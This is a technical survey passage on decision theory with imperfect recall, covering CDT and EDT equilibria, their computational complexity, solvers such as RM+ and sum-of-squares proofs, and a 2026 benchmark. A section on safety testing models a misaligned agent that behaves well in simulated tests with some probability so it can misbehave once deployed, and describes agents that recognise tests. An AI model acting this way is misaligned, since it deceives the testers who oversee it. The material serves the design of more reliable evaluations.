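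In 2024 Tewolde and colleagues removed the condition by measuring gains *ex ante*, as additions to the payoff expected at the start. They illustrate the difference with the earlier game that pays 2 for "right, right", 1 for "left, left" and 0 for a mismatch, except that the player now remembers the first choice. Suppose the player's first choice is left with a small probability ε, and the second is always right. After a first choice of left, switching the second choice to left gains 1 *de se* but only ε *ex ante*, because the player reaches that situation with probability ε. With gains measured *ex ante*, finding a CDT equilibrium is CLS-complete for all single-player games.

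They argue that this perspective suits AI systems and teams, which should judge an action by its effect on the overall payoff, while the *de se* perspective may fit people who care about their present selves. With this change, however, an approximate equilibrium may contain poor choices in situations that seldom arise. The *ex-ante* value can also fall outside the range of possible payoffs. For example, if exiting at any of n indistinguishable nodes yields a payoff of 1 and the player always continues, the formula gives a deviation to exiting a value of n, because it adds a separate gain for each visit. This doesn't affect which strategies are exact equilibria, since those depend only on how actions compare with each other.

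A CDT equilibrium can be found in polynomial time at inverse-polynomial precision. Gradient descent finds one by repeatedly moving a strategy slightly in the direction of steepest improvement. The number of steps is polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error, so the method is practical for an error of one in a thousand but not for an error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

These results concern finding any CDT equilibrium, whatever its value. Deciding whether a game has a CDT equilibrium worth at least a given target t is NP-hard, and the same is true for EDT equilibria. This is because an optimal strategy is an equilibrium of both kinds, so an equilibrium worth at least t exists exactly when some strategy is worth at least t.

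### EDT equilibria

In a game with one information set, every EDT equilibrium is optimal, so hardness results for finding the optimum also apply to finding an EDT equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues concluded in 2023 that no polynomial-time algorithm can find EDT equilibria in general, even at inverse-polynomial precision, unless NP = ZPP. Without absentmindedness, EDT and CDT equilibria coincide, and finding one is CLS-complete. For games with absentmindedness, Tewolde and colleagues knew of no complexity class that exactly characterized the problem.

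The graph game, in which a forgetful player tries to name two neighboring vertices, shows the contrast with CDT. A player can find a CDT equilibrium by starting with any vertex and adding, one at a time, vertices that neighbor all those chosen so far, until none is left. Choosing evenly among the vertices of the resulting clique is a CDT equilibrium, because no outside vertex has more neighbors in the clique than a member has. But the clique may be much smaller than the largest one. In the earlier graph with four vertices, the procedure may stop at C and D, which is worth 1/2, while the only EDT equilibrium is the even choice among A, B and C, worth 2/3.

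Checking an equilibrium also differs between the two theories. Under CDT, the expected payoff of a deviation at a single visit is linear in the probabilities of the new actions. If no pure action improves on the strategy, no mixture does, so the check needs only one number per action. An EDT deviation changes every visit, so its payoff is a polynomial of higher degree, and a mixture can beat every pure action. At (C, X) in the running example, L, C and R all earn 0, while the even mixture of L and R earns 5/4. In the graph game, checking that an even choice among k mutual neighbors is an EDT equilibrium requires ruling out a clique of k + 1. Because no quick check is known, the argument of Megiddo and Papadimitriou does not rule out NP-hardness for finding an EDT equilibrium, even though one always exists.

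The graph game needs as many actions as there are vertices. In 2024 Tewolde and colleagues found that if the number of actions per information set is instead bounded by a constant, finding an EDT equilibrium is PLS-complete at inverse-exponential precision and takes polynomial time at inverse-polynomial precision.

The algorithm behind both statements searches for an information set where changing the rule would raise the expected payoff by more than ε, adopts the best rule there and repeats. With payoffs between 0 and 1, it makes at most 1/ε changes. Each round requires maximizing a polynomial over the action probabilities at one information set, which takes polynomial time if the number of actions there is bounded by a constant. Without that bound, this step may be as hard as finding the largest clique in a graph.

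The hardness proof is a reduction from local Max-Cut. In local Max-Cut, each edge of a graph has a weight, and the task is to divide the vertices into two sides so that moving any single vertex to the other side does not increase the total weight of the edges between the sides. Alejandro Schäffer and Mihalis Yannakakis showed in 1991 that this problem is PLS-complete.

A game built from a weighted graph shows why absentmindedness matters here. Each vertex has an information set with the actions "left" and "right". Chance picks either an edge or a vertex. If it picks an edge, the player chooses a side for each end and earns the edge's weight if the sides differ. If it picks a vertex, the player chooses a side for it twice and earns a bonus if the choices match. With the probabilities at the other vertices fixed, the bonus makes the payoff a convex function of the probability of "left" at each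 vertex, so the payoff is highest when that probability is 0 or 1. Every EDT equilibrium is therefore a division of the vertices into two sides that cannot be improved by moving a single vertex.

Tossing a fair coin at every information set is a CDT equilibrium of the same game, so finding one requires no search. Each neighbor is equally likely to be on either side, and the other choice for the same vertex is equally likely to match or not, so no single deviation changes the expected payoff. In a graph with one edge and all payoffs equal to 1, coin tossing earns 1/2 in expectation, while every EDT equilibrium earns 1.

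Complexity theorists believe that CLS is strictly smaller than PLS. If so, finding an EDT equilibrium is harder than finding a CDT equilibrium, even with two actions per information set. Proving that the two classes differ would also prove that P differs from NP.

| Task | Inverse-exponential precision | Inverse-polynomial precision |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a target payoff is achievable | NP-complete | NP-complete |
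| Find an EDT equilibrium, any number of actions | PLS-hard; not polynomial unless NP = ZPP | Not polynomial unless NP = ZPP |
| Find an EDT equilibrium, bounded number of actions | PLS-complete | Polynomial |
| Find a CDT equilibrium | CLS-complete | Polynomial |

With several players, finding a CDT equilibrium is PPAD-complete, as is finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game. An EDT equilibrium may not exist, and deciding whether one does is Σ₂ᵖ-complete even in the approximate version of the problem. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains NP and is probably larger.

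The 2024 paper leaves open the exact complexity class of finding an EDT equilibrium when the number of actions is unbounded, and therefore whether this is easier than finding an optimal strategy. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies algorithms for CDT equilibria and does not settle the question.

### Does easier computation favor causal decision theory?

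Both papers end with this question and leave it unanswered. Tewolde and colleagues asked in 2023 whether easier computation supports using CDT equilibria "at least for certain purposes", and in 2024 whether causal reasoning is more suitable for agents with limited computing power. There is a reasonable case for answering yes. An agent can't follow advice it can't compute, and under standard assumptions CDT equilibria are easier to find in general, with one player or several. A causal reasoner can also quickly check whether a plan is stable by comparing one number per action, while an evidential reasoner may have to solve a clique problem.

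Finding a CDT equilibrium cannot be harder than finding an EDT equilibrium, since every EDT equilibrium is also a CDT equilibrium. It is easier because additional strategies qualify, including (C, X), which earns nothing, and tossing a coin in the Max-Cut game. EDT equilibria can also fall far short of the optimum. But finding a good CDT equilibrium, rather than just any one, is again NP-hard.

The computational advantage is also confined to certain games. Without absentmindedness, the two theories have the same equilibria, so neither has an advantage. With absentmindedness but few actions per information set, both kinds of equilibrium take polynomial time to find at coarse precision. A gap at coarse precision can therefore be proven only for games with absentmindedness and many actions per information set.

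Worst-case results may also not reflect the games an agent is likely to meet. In their 2026 experiments, Tewolde and colleagues ran algorithms that search only for CDT equilibria, and the algorithms reached the optimal payoff in the reported cases where it was known. However, these were the smaller instances, and the team also constructed a game in which all their algorithms end at an arbitrarily bad CDT equilibrium. Still, if a search for CDT equilibria often finds an optimal strategy, it often finds an EDT equilibrium too.

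The complexity results support using CDT equilibrium as a stopping point for an algorithm. They give much weaker support to causal decision theory as an account of rational choice, because an evidential reasoner can run the same algorithm and treat the result as an approximation that might be improved.

### Reaching the optimum by changing beliefs

Another defense of causal decision theory concerns the agent's beliefs. In games with imperfect recall, GT beliefs ensure that the optimal strategy is among the strategies a causal reasoner can accept. Cooper and colleagues asked in 2024 whether suitable beliefs can do the same in Newcomb's problem and similar problems, where the agent's choice is evidence about a prediction or about someone else's behavior.

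In Newcomb's problem, the agent might suppose that the predictor works by simulating them, and that they could be the simulation. Taking only the closed box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in it if the agent is the simulation, and forgoes $1,000 if the agent is real. If the agent gives both possibilities equal credence, taking only the closed box yields $499,500 more on average than taking both, so CDT recommends it.

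The general method, called Generalised Generalised Thirding, gives the agent more credence in being a part of the environment the more strongly that part responds to a small change in the agent's policy. If the response is differentiable (has a slope everywhere), a causal reasoner can accept exactly those policies that meet the first-order conditions for a maximum. These always include the optimal policy, but there may be others.

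One of the paper's examples shows how bad the other equilibria can be. Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who decides twice, forgets her first decision before making the second, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. She believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. This would be true if Theodora simulated Dorothea three times before each decision and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea would then have six simulated copies, so she assigns a probability of 6/7 to being a simulation.

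With these beliefs, a causal reasoner can settle on p = 0, p ≈ 0.36 or p ≈ 0.88, with expected payoffs of about 2.08, 1.68 and 2.19 respectively. The last is the optimum, but p ≈ 0.36 is the worst policy available. It meets the first-order conditions because the payoff curve is flat at its minimum as well as at its maximum.

If the response can be discontinuous, even an optimal policy may be unacceptable. Cooper and colleagues construct a problem whose only optimal policy is unacceptable to a causal reasoner under any belief rule that meets two modest requirements. The rule must assign some credence to being any exact copy of the agent that exists with positive probability, and none to being in a situation that cannot occur.

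## Algorithms, and the AI problems they are tested on

Designers may want an AI system to forget some of what it learns. A medical AI that looks for blood donors has to ask people about their health, and they will answer more readily if it deletes what it learns about anyone it turns down. Tewolde and colleagues gave this example in 2026. They also described an inventor who must reveal an idea to get funding, but risks having it stolen by whoever hears it. An AI agent could assess the idea for the investor and then forget it.

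*Simplifying Imperfect Recall Games* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2025) mentions another use, in which a program runs on several machines that keep information from one another for privacy. The copies share a goal and a set of rules but no memory, so together they form one player with imperfect recall. If two copies meet the same situation in one run, they must follow the same rule, just as the driver must at the two junctions.

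Safety testers have another reason to want agents with imperfect recall. They test AI agents in simulations before deployment, and an agent that recognizes a simulation can behave well there and differently afterwards. Software in some Volkswagen diesel cars similarly detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them, which led to the 2015 scandal. A reliable test therefore needs an agent that can't tell simulation from deployment and doesn't remember whether it has already been simulated.

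### A game of tests and deployment

In the simulation problems of Tewolde and colleagues, test and deployment belong to the same information set. The agent may know that tests exist, how likely they are and what happens if it fails one, but it can't tell which situation it is in. AI models sometimes say during tests that they may be under evaluation. This suspicion is compatible with the game model if it is just as strong in deployment. If an agent suspects a test mainly when there is one, it can act differently in tests and in deployment, and the game model no longer applies.

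In one example from the 2026 study, a misaligned agent earns 10 for acting badly in deployment and 1 for acting well. Before deployment, the tester runs a simulation with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, a second one with probability 4/5. Acting badly in a simulation ends the game with a payoff of 0. If the agent acts well with probability g, its expected payoff is

U(g) = (1/5 + 4g/25 + 16g²/25)(10 − 9g).

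The first factor is the probability of reaching deployment, and the second is the average payoff there. Always acting well is worth 1, and always acting badly is worth 2. The optimum is to act well with probability g ≈ 0.55, which is worth about 2.43. Without tests, the agent would always act badly.

Always acting badly is nevertheless a CDT equilibrium. An agent with this plan is in deployment with probability 1/5 and in the first simulation with probability 4/5. Acting well just once yields 1 in deployment. In the simulation it yields 2 on average, since the agent then has a 1/5 chance of reaching deployment and earning 10. The overall average is 1.8, less than the 2 from acting badly. A tester whose algorithm stops at this equilibrium would wrongly predict that the agent never behaves well.

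### Gradient descent and regret matching

Finding an optimal strategy is NP-hard. Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026) report in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* that finding a local optimum is also NP-hard, even with a single information set, two decisions in a row and no chance nodes. Algorithms for large games therefore usually aim for a CDT equilibrium, which is a KKT point of the payoff polynomial.

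The size of each step in gradient descent depends on a learning rate η. For the driver, each step replaces c with

c + η(2 − 3c),

and moves the result back to 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range. From c = 1/2 with η = 0.1, the next values are 0.55, 0.585 and about 0.61, and each step removes 30% of the remaining distance to 2/3. With η = 0.001, halving the distance takes about 230 steps. With η = 1 the strategy jumps to 1, then to 0, then back to 1, and never settles. The user has to find a suitable rate by trial and error.

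Regret matching needs no learning rate. It keeps a running total for each action, called the action's regret. In every round, it computes the slope of the payoff with respect to each action's probability, subtracts the average slope, weighted by the current strategy's probabilities, and adds the difference to that action's total. The next strategy gives each action a probability proportional to its total, ignoring negative totals. The variant RM+ also resets negative totals to zero after every round.

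At c = 1/2, the driver's slopes are 3 for continuing and 2 for exiting, and their average, weighted by the strategy's probabilities, is 2.5. Continuing gets a regret of 0.5 and exiting gets −0.5, which RM+ resets to 0. Only continuing has positive regret, so the next strategy is c = 1. There the slopes are 2 and 4 and the weighted average is 2, so exiting gains a regret of 2. The totals are now 0.5 for continuing and 2 for exiting, so the next c is 0.5/2.5 = 0.2.

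| Round | c | Slope, continue | Slope, exit | Totals afterwards (continue, exit) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 0.5, 0 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.5, 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 2.74, 1.44 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 2.69 | 2.62 | 2.76, 1.40 | 1.333 |
| 5 | 0.664 | 2.67 | 2.66 | 2.77, 1.39 | 1.333 |

The values of c then approach 2/3. The payoff falls twice before it rises. Gradient descent with a small learning rate avoids these drops. Regret matching was already central to programs that beat professional poker players, but theorists had guarantees for it mainly in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss.

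### What theory guarantees for RM+

*Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) proves that RM+ reaches a KKT point with error at most ε within O(1/ε⁴) rounds. If the regrets stay bounded, it takes O(1/ε²) rounds.

The proof has to deal with steps that lower the payoff, like the driver's second and third. When the totals are large, one more round changes their proportions only slightly, and each small step raises the payoff. The totals can't stay small for long, because their overall size grows in every round in which the strategy is still far from a KKT point. RM+ therefore cannot cycle forever among such strategies.

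For a game with one information set, such as the driver's, the 1/ε⁴ bound holds for any initial totals. It also holds for games without absentmindedness if the algorithm updates the information sets in turn. For games with absentmindedness and several information sets, the bound holds if the totals start above a threshold that depends on how quickly the slopes can change. The totals usually start at zero, and in that case the proven bound is only 1/ε⁸, for a version of the algorithm that skips any information set where the possible gain is already at most ε.

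Plain regret matching has no such guarantee. Anagnostides and colleagues construct two-player games with a common payoff in which it needs exponentially many rounds to get near an equilibrium. Each game is equivalent to a single-player game in which the player picks a row of a table, forgets it and then picks a column. Plain regret matching is slow in these games because it lets totals become negative. If an action has a total of −100 and now gains 1 per round, plain regret matching does not play it for 100 rounds, while RM+ would have reset the total to zero and would play the action after one round.

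These bounds are far too weak to explain how fast RM+ is in practice. For an error of one in a million, 1/ε⁴ is 10²⁴, whereas the 2026 experiments allowed at most 6,000 rounds.

### The 2026 benchmark

In February 2026, Tewolde and colleagues published the first benchmark for decision problems with imperfect recall. It contains 61 games, ranging in size from 86 to about 23 million nodes.

Twenty of the test problems are simulation problems. Some have several scenarios and several rounds of deployment. For example, a tester might try a language model on essays, code and emotional support. The agent may then behave well in one scenario just to get the chance to misbehave in another.

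Another 23 games model the search for suitable candidates under privacy rules. The candidates are vertices of a graph, and the suitable ones form connected groups that the agent can't see. In each round the agent picks a candidate. It remembers the suitable ones it finds but forgets the unsuitable ones, so it may pick the same unsuitable candidate again. One version is like playing Battleship without remembering any misses.

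A small example shows why randomizing helps here. Suppose one of ten candidates is suitable and the agent has two attempts. With memory, it would try two different people and succeed with probability 20%. If it forgets a failed first attempt and uses a pure strategy, it picks the same person twice and succeeds with probability 10%. If it instead picks at random each time, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9² = 19%.

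The remaining 18 games have randomly generated trees, with 3 to 5 actions per decision and payoffs between 0 and 1. They are included in case the other games happen to favor one algorithm.

Tewolde and colleagues compared eight solvers. Gurobi, a commercial program, searches for a global optimum and stops when it has proved that it found one. The other seven use only gradients and look for KKT points. Three of them are gradient descent, an "optimistic" version that uses the last gradient to predict the next, and AMSGrad, which adapts its step sizes to past gradients. The other four are regret matching (RM), RM+ and a predictive version of each.

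Each run stopped when the error fell to one in a million, after 6,000 rounds, or after four hours (twelve for the three largest search problems), whichever came first. The slope-based solvers started from 12 random strategies per game, and the reported results are medians. In the table below, "best payoff" means the highest payoff among the eight solvers, and a tie counts for every solver that reached it.

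| Solver | Converged | Best payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| Optimistic gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |
| Predictive regret matching | 78.7% | 73.8% |
| Predictive RM+ | 80.3% | 70.5% |

Gurobi did not finish any simulation problem with more than 100,000 nodes, or any other problem with more than 20,000. On a simulation problem with 13,000 nodes, it took over four minutes, while RM+ reached the same payoff in one second. On a problem with 4 million nodes, RM+ took 7 minutes and gradient descent took 45.

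AMSGrad converged most often, but it had the advantage of more tuning. Its reported result for each game comes from whichever of 27 combinations of settings converged fastest, while gradient descent had four learning rates to choose from and regret matching had nothing to tune. Faster convergence also did not always lead to a better strategy. On a search problem with 2.2 million nodes, AMSGrad finished in 23 minutes with a payoff of 15.87, while RM+ took more than three hours but reached 16.36.

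RM+'s payoff advantage comes mostly from the search problems. On the simulation problems, all seven slope-based solvers reached the same payoffs. On the three largest random games, AMSGrad's median payoff was 0.01 higher than RM+'s.

In the paper's main table, the slope-based solvers matched every optimum that Gurobi found, but the full results include games where they fell short. On a random game with about 12,200 nodes, Gurobi took almost two hours to prove that the optimum was 1.00, while the median was 0.97 for gradient descent and 0.93 for RM+. On another random game, with 42,000 nodes, Gurobi ran out of time but still found a strategy worth 0.69, compared with 0.65 for RM+ and 0.55 for gradient descent.

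The shortfall can be much larger. Tewolde and colleagues construct a family of payoff polynomials for which all these methods do badly,

f(x) = (xᵏ − ε)²/ε,

where x is a probability. With ε = 0.1 and k = 50, the optimum is x = 1, worth 8.1. But f falls slightly as x increases from 0 to about 0.95, so a run that starts anywhere in that range ends at x = 0, worth 0.1. This happens to about 95% of random starts, and other values of ε and k make both the shortfall and its probability as large as one likes.

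In other examples only one family of methods fails. Suppose a player visits the same information set four times and earns 16 for choosing left, left, right, right, and nothing otherwise. If p is the probability of left, the expected payoff is 16p²(1−p)², which reaches its maximum of 1 at p = 1/2. If p starts anywhere between 0 and 1 except 1/2, regret matching puts all probability on one action after the first round. It stays there because the payoff and both slopes are 0. Gradient descent reaches the optimum if it starts close enough. For a different polynomial, with a low peak in the middle and higher payoffs at both ends, regret matching reaches the optimum through the same large first step, while gradient descent can get stuck at the low peak.

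### Games with milder forgetting

Polynomial-time algorithms can solve any single-player game with A-loss recall, which means that any information the player loses can be traced to forgetting their own earlier actions. The game in which a player picks left or right, forgets which, and picks again meets this condition. The 3SAT game does not, because its player also loses information about which clause chance picked.

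Gimbert and colleagues extended this class in 2025 by changing the order of decisions. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob form a team. A three-sided die shows 0, 1 or 2, and each of them chooses heads or tails. They win if their choices match on an even number or differ on an odd one. Alice learns only whether the die shows 2, and Bob learns nothing. Treated as one player, the team knows something about the die when Alice chooses and has forgotten it when Bob does, so it lacks A-loss recall. But Bob's choice doesn't depend on anything before it, so he can choose first. The payoff polynomial stays the same, and the player now forgets only Bob's choice. An algorithm can find such a reordering, or determine that none exists, in time proportional to the size of the game.

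They also proved that every game without absentmindedness has an equivalent game with A-loss recall, though the new game may be exponentially larger, as one would expect from the NP-hardness results. None of these methods covers the absent-minded driver game, because it involves absentmindedness.

*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, by Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), has the same restriction. It assumes that a player always knows how many moves have taken place, which rules out absentmindedness. Its method is mainly for games between two teams, and works well when a parameter k, roughly the amount of information a player can forget, is small. The size of the representation is at most proportional to the number of nodes times (b+1)ᵏ⁺¹, where b is the largest number of actions at any decision. The paper also proves a lower bound that applies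 to single-player games too. Under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption that 3SAT takes exponential time, no algorithm can run in time that is a function of k alone times a polynomial in the number of nodes.

### Proving that a strategy is optimal

Sum-of-squares methods also work with absentmindedness, and they prove that the strategy they find is optimal. For the driver, the proof takes one line:

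4/3 − (4c − 3c²) = 3(c − 2/3)².

A square is never negative, so no strategy is worth more than 4/3, and c = 2/3 achieves it. The driver with three junctions, whose payoff is 6c²(1−c), needs a slightly longer proof:

8/9 − 6c²(1−c) = (2 + 6c)(c − 2/3)².

Since c is a probability, 2 + 6c is positive, and the right-hand side can't be negative. "Always exit" is a CDT equilibrium of this game, and an algorithm that follows slopes and starts there would stay there. The proof shows that the true optimum is 8/9.

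A computer can search for such proofs by semidefinite programming, a kind of optimization for which efficient algorithms exist. The search proceeds in levels, each allowing polynomials of higher degree in the proof and giving an upper bound on the best payoff at least as tight as the previous one. Zheng and colleagues show that these bounds always approach the optimum. For almost all choices of payoffs, adding the KKT conditions makes the bound equal the optimum at some finite level, but nobody knows in advance which one.

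Without absentmindedness, some pure strategy is optimal, so the search can restrict every probability to 0 or 1. The bound is then exact at level ℓ + 1, where ℓ is the number of information sets. With two actions per information set, however, the program at that level involves a matrix with at least 2ˡ rows, one for each pure strategy, so the guarantee is no better than trying every pure strategy. The method saves time only if an earlier level is exact.

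The first level is exact if the game is SOS-concave. A payoff function is concave if its graph never bends upward, in which case every CDT equilibrium is optimal. It is SOS-concave if a sum-of-squares formula proves that it is concave. The driver's payoff 4c − 3c² meets this condition because its second derivative is −6 everywhere. With separate variables for continuing and exiting, the payoff becomes 4ce + c², which is not concave when c and e can vary independently. The driver's game therefore meets the condition only if one variable is first eliminated using c + e = 1, as Zheng and colleagues do in their experiments. The game with three junctions fails the condition because its payoff bends upward for c below 1/3.

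In those experiments, Zheng and colleagues generated 50 random payoff polynomials for each game size, with three actions per information set. The first available level found and certified the optimum in every reported game. Gradient descent, started 100 times per game, reached the optimum in 71% to 88% of runs on average, depending on game size. A few restarts are therefore usually enough to find the optimum, but they don't prove that it is optimal. On some games only about 1% of runs succeeded, and at that rate 100 independent runs would all miss the optimum more than a third of the time.

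Computing time limits the sum-of-squares method to small games. For polynomials of degree 6, the average time rose from 0.09 seconds with two information sets to 28 minutes with six. The largest games tested, with nine information sets and degree 4, took about 44 minutes each. Some games in the benchmark of Tewolde and colleagues have around 800 information sets.
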